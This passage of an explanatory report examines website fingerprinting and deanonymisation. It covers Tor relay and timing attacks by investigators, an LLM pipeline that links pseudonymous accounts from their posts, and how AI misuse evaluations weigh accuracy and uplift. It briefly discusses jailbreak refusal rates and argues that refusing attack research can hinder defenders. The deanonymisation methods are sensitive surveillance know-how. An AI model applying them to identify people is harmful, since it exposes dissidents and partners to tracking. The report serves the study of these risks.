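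Given this evidence, a leading general model could probably help a novice run Deep Fingerprinting on the public dataset, and could plausibly rebuild the classifier from the paper alone. Since the code is already public, this might only save some time and expertise. None of these studies tested whether a model could get similar accuracy on newly recorded traffic, where the students reached 48% and the main difficulties were recording and labelling.

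### No direct test of a general model

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of general models on traffic-analysis tasks. Such a test could have a model label traces itself, or it could compare how well classifiers built by novices with and without a model's help work on unseen traffic. The 2025 agent study instead measured how useful agent-made data was to experts who had already built everything else.

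Recent papers with similar titles examine AI services as targets. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) covers attacks on cloud-based language models, and *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) studies what encrypted traffic reveals about people who use AI agents. High accuracy in these papers means that an outside observer can easily recognise someone's use of an AI service. It does not measure how much the service could help an attacker.

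## How Tor users and pseudonymous people have been identified in practice

Police and researchers have identified many Tor users, but no public case appears to have relied on website fingerprinting. In the largest study of court records, most identifications came from the users' own mistakes.

### Mistakes in the court record

Tippe and Tippe (2024), in *Onion Services in the Wild*, examined 136 US court cases involving onion services, which are websites and other services hosted inside Tor. They chose court records because prosecutors have to explain how investigators found the defendant to win a conviction. The methods varied with the offence, but investigators relied mainly on users' mistakes. Technical attacks were much rarer, and attacks on the Tor protocol itself were exceptionally rare, although a single protocol attack could expose many people.

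Tor hides a user's IP address but does not change what the user sends. Tippe and Tippe describe an earlier project in which researchers collected Bitcoin addresses from onion services and identified a few users by comparing the addresses with public posts on Twitter and other social media. Another team wrote a program that searches onion services for revealing details, such as a server's real IP address on an error page. Neither method requires access to anyone's traffic, though police may need a court order to get a name from the company behind an account.

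An operator's home internet connection can also help identify them. According to heise online's *Boystown investigations*, a German forum on Tor went offline briefly every day, and the outages matched the forced daily reconnection of the operator's broadband line. The match reportedly helped police seize the forum in 2017.

The 136 cases are not a representative sample. Tippe and Tippe found them through US Department of Justice press releases. For the search term "Darknet", which mostly returned drug cases, they used only the first ten pages of results. The study is good evidence that mistakes matter a great deal, but it does not establish the exact share of investigations that depend on them.

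### The relay attack of 2014

On 4 July 2014 the Tor Project removed about 115 relays that had joined the network in January and were apparently trying to identify people who ran or used onion services. *Tor security advisory* (arma, 2014), a post signed with a developer's username, describes the attack.

Before connecting to an onion service, a Tor client must look it up at a relay that acts as a directory. When a client used one of the attacking relays for this lookup, the relay hid the service's name in a signal sent back along the circuit. If the attackers also ran the client's guard relay, they could read the signal there and link the user's IP address to that service.

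This was a form of end-to-end correlation, but the attackers added their own signal instead of comparing natural traffic patterns. No other relays sent such signals, so a match was almost certain to be correct, and the base-rate problem that affects fingerprinting hardly arose.

The attackers' main difficulty was getting clients to use their relays as guards. Their relays made up about 6.4% of Tor's guard capacity, and each client used three guards at the time. If clients chose guards in proportion to capacity, about 18% had at least one attacking guard at any moment. The share affected over five months would have been higher, because clients changed their guards periodically.

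Running the relays took no legal authority and little money. A comment under the advisory estimated the server rent at about $17,000. The attackers probably could not see which pages people loaded, or even whether someone who looked up a service went on to visit it. Fingerprinting might have revealed this, and arma mentioned the possibility in the comments, but there is no public evidence that the attackers tried it.

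The Tor Project attributed the attack to researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order on Defendant's Motion to Compel* (2016) links the university to the prosecution of Brian Farrell, who was charged with helping to run Silk Road 2.0, a drug market on Tor. The university's Software Engineering Institute had identified his internet address while running relays for research funded by the US Department of Defense, and police obtained the address with a subpoena. The judge ruled that the institute had not carried out a search under the Fourth Amendment, reasoning that Tor users disclose their addresses to strangers who run relays.

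The order does not describe the technique, so it doesn't establish that the institute found Farrell through the attack the Tor Project had detected. Who paid is also disputed. The Tor Project's *Did the FBI Pay a University to Attack Tor Users?* (2015) says the project had been told that the FBI paid the university at least $1 million. FCW's *CMU denies working for the FBI in targeting Tor users* (2015) quotes the university's reply that it complies with subpoenas and "receives no funding for its compliance". That reply doesn't address who paid for the research itself, and the court order names the Defense Department as the funder, not the FBI.

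### Timing analysis by German police

In September 2024, German journalists reported that the Federal Criminal Police Office had used timing analysis to find a suspected operator of Boystown, a site for sharing child sexual abuse material. The suspect used Ricochet, a messaging program that works through onion services. According to heise online's reconstruction, police exchanged messages with him and watched several hundred relays for packets of matching size and timing. Because they knew when they had sent each message, they eventually identified the guard relay he was using.

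Police then needed help from his internet provider. Matthias Marx of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, saw some of the case documents and summarised the public findings on his website, marx.wtf. A court in Frankfurt ordered Telefónica, which runs the O2 network, to report which of its customers connected to that guard. The order allowed up to three months of surveillance, but police had what they needed within days. heise online suggests that the resulting list was short and that police used ordinary investigative work to identify him, since connecting to a particular guard proves very little about a person.

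It is unclear how many people the police identified this way. marx.wtf reports four successful deanonymisations in one investigation. According to Kohrt's (2024) summary in *Update on an upcoming German broadcasting story about Tor/Onion Services*, the broadcaster's press release reports only that police identified a guard four times, twice for Ricochet, which is one step towards identifying a person. SecurityWeek's *Tor Responds to Reports of German Police Deanonymizing Users* refers to at least one identified user.

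The Tor Project, which had not been shown the documents, replied in *Is Tor still safe to use?* (isabela and pavel, 2024). It believed that police had fully identified one user, whose old version of Ricochet lacked a protection against attacks that reveal a user's guard. But the attacks took place between 2019 and 2021, and Ricochet's successor did not include that protection until June 2022, so switching to the latest version at the time would not have provided it.

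marx.wtf also cites one of the journalists as saying that ordinary onion services were affected in two of the cases. In an October update, isabela and pavel said they could not confirm whether the affected service had been protected, but thought it probably had not.

In *Dark web* (Linow and Muno, 2024), Marx and the journalist Daniel Mossbrucker both said that people who only browse with Tor Browser had little to fear from this method, and Marx saw "no evidence" of a risk to them. Someone running an onion service or a messenger stays connected for long periods and can be contacted repeatedly, which gives investigators more chances to cause traffic they can recognise than someone reading a website does.

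None of these accounts involved fingerprinting. The police were already talking to the suspect and wanted only his address, so they did not have to guess which site an unknown person was visiting.

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) have since shown, in *On the Effectiveness of NetFlow-Based Deanonymization of Tor Onion Services*, that a similar attack can locate an onion service using much cruder data. They used the kind of traffic summary that internet providers keep to manage their networks, such as a count for each minute based on one packet in every thousand. They attacked only their own servers, so the study doesn't document what police do, but it shows that an agency with access to a large provider may not need detailed packet recordings.

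### Flaws in Tor Browser

A browser flaw can reveal a user's IP address without any traffic analysis. *Tor Browser flaw lets websites uncover users' IP addresses* (Mann, 2026), published on 27 November, reported that a malicious website could have made Tor Browser connect directly to an attacker's server, exposing the visitor's public IP address. The Tor Project had already fixed the flaw in version 15.0.23, announced on 15 September in *New Release* (ma1, 2026). The report is not evidence that anyone used the flaw against real visitors.

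The FBI used software flaws against real people in its investigation of Playpen, another child-abuse site on Tor. In a brief filed in one of the resulting prosecutions, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2016), a digital rights group, argued that each use of the FBI's malware involved several searches and seizures, and that the single court-issued warrant behind them was unconstitutionally broad. The malware ran on the users' own computers. Fingerprinting would have been unnecessary because the FBI already knew which site they were visiting.

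### What the public record leaves out

US court records are a poor place to look for evidence of fingerprinting. Most of these investigations started from a known onion service and tried to find the people running or using it, whereas fingerprinting starts from a known connection and tries to identify the site being visited. Fingerprinting would be most useful to a state looking for readers of banned material, which may never have to explain its methods in open court.

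Even in US courts, the method used to identify someone can stay secret. Tippe and Tippe note that judges may seal or redact documents to protect ongoing investigations. When Farrell asked for more detail about how the institute had found him, the judge refused because the method was not material to his defence. In another case, quoted by marx.wtf, the defence complained that prosecutors claimed to know only that the United Kingdom had supplied a suspect's address as a "tip", not how it had been recovered. In the filing, the defence connects the tip to a joint research project on Tor guards. The Tor Project has called wider claims about that operation speculation.

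An agency could also use a fingerprinting match only as a lead, as Panchenko and colleagues suggested, and build its case on other evidence. The case file might then record a search warrant and a seized laptop, but not the traffic analysis that led police to the house.

Fingerprinting might also leave no signs on the network. The Tor Project could detect the 2014 attack because the attacking relays altered the traffic they carried. A guard relay that only records cells looks the same as an honest one, and an internet provider can record its customers' traffic without running a relay.

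The absence of public cases is therefore only weak evidence against secret use. If, for illustration, a secret fingerprinting programme had a one-in-ten chance of becoming public, hearing nothing would reduce the odds that one exists by only a tenth. The public record is better evidence that investigators have often succeeded without fingerprinting.

### Linking accounts through what people write

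Someone who uses Tor without technical errors may still reveal their job, city and hobbies in posts under a pseudonym. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, February 2026) tested whether language models could identify people from such details. The paper does not study network traffic.

In their largest test across two platforms, the team tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same people's accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, among about 89,000 candidates. They knew the correct matches because these users had linked to LinkedIn from their forum profiles. The team removed the links, names and other direct identifiers before the test.

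The attack had four stages. A language model summarised what each person had revealed about themselves. A search then compared those summaries by meaning and returned 100 likely candidates, from which other models selected the best match or none. Finally, the models gave a confidence score, which the team used to set the threshold for accepting a match.

The table gives recall, here the share of the 987 people whose account the attack correctly found. The older method is adapted from a well-known attack that matched anonymous Netflix ratings with public film reviews:

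| Method | At 90% precision | At 98% precision | At 99% precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Older matching method | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Search by meaning only | 26.3% | 16.1% | 4.4% |
| Search, then model reasoning (low effort) | 55.0% | 44.8% | 36.0% |
| Search, then model reasoning (high effort) | 54.2% | 50.0% | 45.1% |

The reasoning stage helped most when the attacker could tolerate very few errors, raising recall at 99% precision from 4.4% to 45.1%. When the team matched Reddit users across film forums using only their opinions of films, recall at 99% precision was 2.8%. Recall depended heavily on how much people had written. At 90% precision, it was 3.1% for people who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more.

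With 1,000 Hacker News candidates, recall at 90% precision was 68.3%, and with 89,000 it was still 55.2%. Extrapolating from this trend, Lermen and colleagues project about 45% for a million candidates and 27% for 100 million, though the latter pool is more than a thousand times larger than any tested. At 99% precision, the same experiment gives a recall of 33.0% for the full pool, well below the 45.1% in the table. The experiment may have used the low-effort setting, which scored 36.0%.

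**People with no match.** In all these tests, every person had an account somewhere in the pool. The 99% precision is therefore closer to a closed-world result than to an open-world one. To see what happens when matches are rare, the team ran a separate test on Reddit histories that they had split in two, with a gap of a year between the halves. They used 5,000 people whose other half was among 10,000 candidates and 5,000 whose other half was not. If *π* is the share of people who have a match, then:

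precision = *π* × recall ÷ (*π* × recall + *π* × false-match rate + (1 − *π*) × false-positive rate)

The false-match rate is the share of people with a match whom the attack links to the wrong account. Dividing the numerator and denominator by *π* gives Wang's formula for *r*-precision, with *r* = (1 − *π*) ÷ *π*. Text and traffic attacks have the same base-rate problem.

Lermen and colleagues report a recall of about 9% at 90% precision even if only one person in 10,000 has a match. This estimate is very uncertain, because that precision requires a false-positive rate of about one in a million and the test included only 5,000 people without a match. A single false positive among them would have reduced precision to about 4%, so the estimate must come from a threshold that produced no false positives. The true false-positive rate could still be as high as about one in 1,700, which would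 make precision less than 2%.

The people in the Hacker News test were probably easier to find than most, because they had chosen to link their accounts to their real names. The team accepts that this may exaggerate recall but argues that false alarms should be no more common among other people. That is plausible for people who reveal little, since the model can decline to answer, but the study could not test this on people who were really trying to hide.

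A smaller experiment did involve people whose identities had been withheld. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI. The researchers gave profiles of 33 who had discussed their past research to an AI agent with web search. It named 11 of them, and the researchers judged nine to be correct, although they could not fully verify the matches. They published no names and did not release the agent. In a related test on 338 Hacker News users, an agent identified 67% of them at 90% precision, for $1 to $4 per profile.

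This route to deanonymisation uses public text, and relies more on what people say than on their writing style. It doesn't require access to a guard relay, an internet provider or recorded traffic. A general model also carries out most of the identification itself, instead of helping someone build a specialised classifier.

Lermen and colleagues point out that a skilled investigator could use the same clues, so AI mainly changes the cost of following them up for thousands of people. They doubt that AI companies can reliably block such use, because each step looks like an ordinary request to summarise, search or compare text.

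## How misuse evaluations could use an accuracy figure

No AI company can test its models for every possible misuse, so each has to choose which harms to measure. OpenAI's published rules, for example, ban customers from using its models for unauthorised surveillance, but they set capability thresholds only for other harms, such as weapons and cyberattacks. Other developers and regulators may choose differently. An evaluator who wants to score how much a model helps with website fingerprinting therefore has to decide what to measure and how much weight to give published accuracy figures.

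### Where surveillance fits in OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company assesses severe risks in order to comply with laws and codes such as California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. None of them mentions surveillance or deanonymisation.

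OpenAI's definition of severe harm may help explain the omission. It includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Fingerprinting harms people one at a time, and a state could use it against thousands of readers without causing such an incident. Cyber offence is the closest category, but OpenAI describes it in terms of large-scale attacks, and an internet provider can record its own customers' traffic without attacking anything.

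OpenAI also has an older set of rules for dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework*. The second version (2025) tracks three areas, one of which is biological and chemical capability. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* adds a list of areas OpenAI was still researching, such as long-range autonomy and deliberate underperformance in tests. Surveillance is not on that list either. The list may change. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026 after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyber capability.

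OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, do cover surveillance. Customers may not monitor or profile people's private information without authorisation, or use the models to infer sensitive attributes. They need OpenAI's approval for police, intelligence or national security work. The policies do not name traffic analysis or deanonymisation, but recording a stranger's connection to find out what they read would almost certainly break the privacy rule.

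A usage policy governs conduct and does not measure what a model can do. OpenAI also relies on this approach for harmful manipulation, arguing that many of the risks, such as influence operations, are easier to address by monitoring how people use a model after release than by testing it beforehand. The same could be true of surveillance, since the harm depends on whose traffic someone is analysing, and a test question may not reveal that. However, monitoring covers only what happens on OpenAI's service. Once users have working code, they can run it on their own computers, where OpenAI cannot see whose traffic they analyse.

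### Refusal and capability

Some tests measure what a model will do when asked, and others measure what it is able to do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, which try to get around a model's safeguards, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. This shows that Astra's safeguards were harder to get around on these tests, but not whether either model could have done what the testers asked.

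Refusals also distort capability scores, because a model that declines a task has not completed it. According to Astra's system card, as quoted in *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, OpenAI counts refusals as successes in some tests, which gives a conservative upper bound on performance.

If an evaluator gives a model 100 traffic-analysis tasks, and the model refuses 40 and completes 30 of the other 60, its raw score is 30%, its score on the tasks it attempted is 50%, and its upper bound is 70%. The raw score describes what an ordinary user would get. The upper bound is more relevant to someone who might get past the safeguards, but it assumes the model would have completed every task it refused. The commentary that quotes the system card suggests Astra's few large gains were probably artefacts of this adjustment.

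A refusal test is a poor fit for traffic analysis because harmless and harmful users ask for much the same help. A student replicating Deep Fingerprinting and a man spying on his partner might both ask a model to fix code that confuses network packets with Tor cells. If the model refused both, it would score well on a refusal test but hinder research that exposes weak defences. A model might also refuse to "deanonymise a Tor user" yet help with each step when asked for it separately. OpenAI warns in a September addition to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings, and the same caution applies to refusals.

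### Uplift and its baseline

Uplift is the difference between what people achieve with an AI system and what they would have achieved without it, so it depends on what they already have. OpenAI uses different baselines for different risks. Its lowest tier for cyber offence includes help equivalent to publicly available resources. Its middle tier for biological and chemical weapons applies when a model gives novices meaningful help compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021.

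Website fingerprinting has extensive public resources. They include Deep Fingerprinting's code and traces, and the analysis code and traces of automated visits that Shadbeh and colleagues released from the guard-relay study. A capable programmer could use these to reproduce much of the laboratory result without help from AI.

A 2021 baseline would include Deep Fingerprinting, but not Robust Fingerprinting (2023), the guard-relay data or modern AI assistants. A new model's score against it would include help that people can already get from older models. A baseline of everything available today would isolate what the new model adds, which is more useful for deciding whether to release it. But if each model is only slightly more helpful than the last, every release could pass that test while the total help available keeps growing, which a fixed baseline would show.

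An evaluator could measure uplift by giving two groups of novices the same task and letting only one group use the model. Suppose 6 of 20 people build a working classifier without the model and 15 of 20 build one with it. The uplift is 45 percentage points, but because the groups are so small, the 95% margin of error is about 28 points.

Comparing accuracy could miss this uplift completely. If everyone who finishes has adapted the same public code, the classifiers in both groups may be about 96% accurate. An evaluator who compared only those classifiers would see no effect from the model, even though it had more than doubled the number of people who produced a working classifier. The evaluator would also need to count the people who failed and record how long the others took.

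If a test uses the public traces, a model may be able to write the classifier from memory because the code was in its training data. The test also skips collection and labelling, which gave the Stanford students the most trouble. A test with newly recorded traffic would include both steps, along with any help from AI agents in producing training traffic.

### The case for treating high accuracy as a warning

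An evaluator could take the best published accuracy as a sign of how serious the threat is or might become. The field's history gives some support for this. Accuracy on undefended Tor traffic went from negligible to nearly perfect within a decade, and Deep Fingerprinting broke a defence that had looked strong three years earlier. Someone who dismissed the laboratory results in 2022, after the exit-relay study, would have had to reconsider when Shadbeh and colleagues reported strong results against a real Tor background.

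Underestimating the threat is also a worse mistake than exaggerating it, because a dissident may go to prison, whereas exaggeration may lead a model to refuse some legitimate requests. OpenAI is similarly cautious in its framework, where it treats the result of a one-time capability test as a lower bound because users may later find ways to get more out of the model. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had.

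This caution concerns uncertainty about what an AI model can do, whereas the 98.3% accuracy figure is well established and describes a small classifier. Improving that classifier to 99% would not make a general model more dangerous. The important uncertainty is whether the general model can help people who could not otherwise carry out the attack, and the published accuracy is no evidence that it can.

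A model's refusal to help with attacks can also do harm, because people who design defences need to run attacks on them. Refusing this work doesn't protect anyone from a state that has its own experts. Shadbeh and colleagues considered a related problem before publishing, and decided that withholding their findings would do Tor more harm than good because well-resourced states may already be capable of these attacks.

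Ranking risks by headline accuracy could also direct attention to the wrong ones. Lermen and colleagues matched people's accounts by what they had written, with 45.1% recall, and a general model carried out most of the attack. An evaluator concerned with AI misuse should probably examine that attack before Deep Fingerprinting, even though Deep Fingerprinting reached 98.3% accuracy.

### The case for leaving accuracy out

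The opposite approach is to ignore the published figure and score only how much the model helps. OpenAI uses similar reasoning for biological and chemical weapons, where its criterion is "meaningful counterfactual assistance", or help that people would not otherwise have had. For traffic analysis, an evaluator would record how many more people complete the attack with the model and how much time or money they save.

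Scoring a model by how much it helps the user, rather than by the classifier's accuracy, avoids crediting the model with work that researchers published years before. It also makes models easier to compare. If two assistants help novices run the same classifier, and one saves them a day while the other saves a month, their scores should differ even though the classifier's accuracy is identical.

But saving one month helps an attacker more if the attack works. Evaluators who ignore accuracy cannot distinguish help with a classifier that gives mostly false alarms from equal help with one that reliably identifies its targets.

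Uplift can also include higher accuracy. A model might improve a classifier by correcting errors in its training data or adapting it to an unfamiliar network. The evaluator would then need to test the classifier on unseen traffic with and without the model's improvements. A figure from a paper cannot replace that test, because it describes a classifier that other people built under other conditions.

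### The same classifier under different assumptions

To use the accuracy figure without exaggerating it, an evaluator can state the conditions under which it holds. Wang's *r*-precision already specifies the ratio of unmonitored to monitored visits, but a misuse evaluation would need to state other conditions too.

**The assumed use.** At one setting in the guard-relay study, Deep Fingerprinting had a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of about 0.2%. The published precision implies that it assigned about 2% of monitored visits to the wrong monitored page. That last figure is uncertain because of rounding, but halving it would change the precision below by only about 0.01 at most. For every 100 visits to monitored pages, the classifier would raise these alarms:

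| *r* | Correct alarms | Wrong monitored page | False alarms from other visits | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 90 | 2 | 2 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 90 | 2 | 20 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 90 | 2 | 200 | 0.31 |

The classifier looks almost perfect when someone uses it to watch for visits to very popular pages, but more than two-thirds of its alarms are wrong when a government uses it to screen everyone for visits to a rarely read blog. The evaluator should choose which use to assess before looking at the results. Otherwise, they can easily pick the ratio of monitored to unmonitored visits that supports a conclusion they have already reached.

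Lower precision does not necessarily mean less harm. If police question someone after every alarm, they do so 94 times at *r* = 10 and 292 times at *r* = 1,000, and most of the extra alarms come from innocent visits. A score that counts only correct identifications would leave out the harm from those false alarms. Evaluators could report correct and false alarms separately so readers can judge both kinds of harm.

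**The age of the training data.** In the same study's drift test, Deep Fingerprinting lost both precision and recall over six months. The published figures for *r* = 10 give a range for precision at higher *r*. In the worst case, where all the false alarms came from unmonitored visits, their number would grow with *r*, and precision at *r* = 100 would be 0.87 for the fresh classifier and 0.34 for the old one. In the best case, where they were all confusions between monitored pages, precision would not change with *r*.

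An evaluator who tests a classifier on the day it is trained should not apply the result to surveillance that lasts for months. Helping an attacker keep an attack working may matter more than helping to start it, so if the AI system can also collect new data and retrain the classifier, the evaluator could test that directly by testing again after two and six months.

**Access to the traffic.** Shadbeh and colleagues ran their guard relay for more than a year before collecting data, so that Tor clients would choose it reliably. An AI assistant could help set up a relay, but it could not eliminate that wait. The relay then handled more than 30,000 client connections a day, which the team counts as separate users. Two to eight million people use Tor daily, so the relay saw between 0.4% and 1.5% of them, and someone looking for one particular user would probably miss that person.

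Access also affects the classifier's performance. In the same study, performance dropped sharply when Conflux hid part of each page load from the guard. An evaluation that uses complete traces therefore assumes that the observer can see the whole connection, as an internet provider can, or that the target isn't using Conflux.

**The baseline.** Uplift, access and accuracy can be combined in a rough estimate. Let *p*₁ be the chance that a user gets the classifier working with the AI system, *p*₀ the chance without it, *a* the share of relevant traffic the user can observe, and *V* the number of visits to monitored pages. Then:

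extra correct alarms = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *a* × recall × *V*

extra false alarms = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *a* × false-positive rate × *r* × *V*

The following illustration uses the guard-relay error rates, *r* = 1,000 and 1,000 visits to monitored pages. For novices, it borrows the gain of 45 percentage points from the hypothetical trial above. For experts with the public code, it assumes a gain of only 2 points:

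| User | Share of traffic observed | Extra correct alarms | Extra false alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Novice running a guard relay | 1% | 4 | 9 |
| Novice at an internet provider | 100% | 405 | 900 |
| Expert at an internet provider | 100% | 18 | 40 |

The results differ by a factor of 100 even though the classifier, its recall and its false-positive rate stay the same. The largest numbers come from the least plausible case, in which a novice can watch everybody's traffic. Most novices have no such access, and an organisation that does can usually hire an expert.

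One exception is a man who controls the home wifi, who can record all of his partner's traffic even if he has no technical training. If she visits monitored pages ten times, the same calculation gives about four extra correct alarms and nine false ones. Those numbers are small, but a single alarm, correct or false, could be dangerous for her. He might also find it easier to look at her phone, so the baseline should include methods other than traffic analysis.

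The formula assumes that the AI system changes only the chance of getting the classifier to work. If it also improves recall or helps the user gain access, the evaluator needs to calculate the expected alarms with and without the system and take the difference. The formula does not capture time saved by someone who would have succeeded anyway. Its accuracy also depends on the estimate of *p*₁ − *p*₀, which nobody appears to have measured for traffic analysis.

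### Two ways of reporting attacks on AI chat services

Researchers face similar choices when they report attacks on the encrypted traffic of AI chat services. Many of these services send an answer in small pieces as the model generates it. Encryption hides the words but only adds a constant to the size of each piece, so an observer can still see a pattern of sizes and pauses.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an observer could use this pattern to tell that somebody was asking about the legality of money laundering. They wrote 100 versions of the question with the help of a language model and sent each one 100 times to 28 chat models. For comparison, they sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They tested the classifiers on wordings of the question that were not in the training data.

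For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier's average precision was above 97%. But nearly half of the test conversations appear to have been about money laundering, a far higher share than is realistic. McDonald and Bar Or therefore also calculated precision with 10,000 other conversations for each one on the topic. For the same 17 models, they report 100% precision at 20% recall, meaning the observer would find one in five of the relevant conversations without any false alarms.

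That is the right question to ask about mass surveillance, but the test was too small to answer it. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of about 2,343 unrelated questions, a fifth of the total. A precision of 100% means that none of them caused a false alarm. If just one had, precision at that recall would have been 4.5%. No result in between was possible, so a single conversation could determine whether the attack looked perfect or nearly useless.

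In the guard-relay study, Shadbeh and colleagues handle such cases more cautiously. When a classifier raises fewer than ten false alarms, they use the highest false-positive rate statistically compatible with the data, calculated with the Wilson score interval. For no false alarms in 2,343 conversations, that rate is about one in 610. At a ratio of 10,000 to 1, the precision reported as 100% could then be anywhere from 1.2% to 100%.

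McDonald and Bar Or acknowledge that they are extrapolating and advise a conservative interpretation, but they give the 100% in their abstract without that warning. They also call their results a lower bound on what an attacker could do, because more training data or longer conversations might help the attacker. But they say that varied real traffic and network noise could make the attack less accurate, so their figures could be too low or too high.

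The background questions may also have been too easy to reject, because most had nothing to do with law or crime. A question about tax evasion might produce an answer similar in length and rhythm to one about money laundering, just as some web pages resemble a monitored page. A test with many such questions would show whether the classifier recognises the topic or only a certain style of legal answer.

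The results are out of date for several services because OpenAI, Mistral, xAI and Microsoft introduced protections between August and October 2025, after the data collection. In a test on one Microsoft-hosted model, adding random padding to each piece of the answer reduced average precision from 97.5% to 92.9%. McDonald and Bar Or thought this was probably enough to remove the practical risk from current attacks. The small drop illustrates how poorly average precision reflects performance when the topic is rare.

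The September 2026 study *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* uses the other style of reporting. Its headline figure is 97.7% for identifying which of ten language models produced an answer. The researchers ran all ten models on their own server and collected 60,000 interactions. They assumed the observer could tell exactly where each interaction began and ended.

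This was a closed world of ten models, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time. The 97.7% is balanced accuracy, which weights each model equally, however often people use it. Suppose one of the ten handles only one conversation in 1,000, and the classifier's errors are spread evenly across the other models. For every 977 conversations it correctly assigned to the rare model, it would wrongly assign about 2,550 others to it. Only 28% of the conversations assigned to that model would be correct, even though none came from outside the list.

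Which model a person uses is usually less sensitive than what they discuss with it. The researchers sorted prompts into six broad categories, such as code generation and summarisation, with 67.4% accuracy using only the traffic from the model's answer. The abstract gives 76.7%. Even a correct label such as "code generation" reveals little about a person, whereas a question about money laundering might interest the police.

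The benchmark's experiments show how accuracy changes with some conditions. Accuracy in identifying the model fell from 98.5% with five candidates to 92.2% with twenty. In another test, rewording the prompts reduced it from 93.2% to 69.5%. An evaluator could use these figures to judge how well the attack works with a longer list of candidate models or unfamiliar wording, but not to estimate false alarms among conversations with models outside the list.

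An evaluator assessing the threat of mass surveillance would learn more from *Whisper Leak*'s approach, if the test were large enough. To show that at least half the alarms are correct when unrelated conversations outnumber target conversations 10,000 to 1 and recall is 20%, researchers would need to test about 190,000 unrelated conversations without a false alarm. That target is realistic, because McDonald and Bar Or had already collected about 109,000 for a separate experiment on one model.
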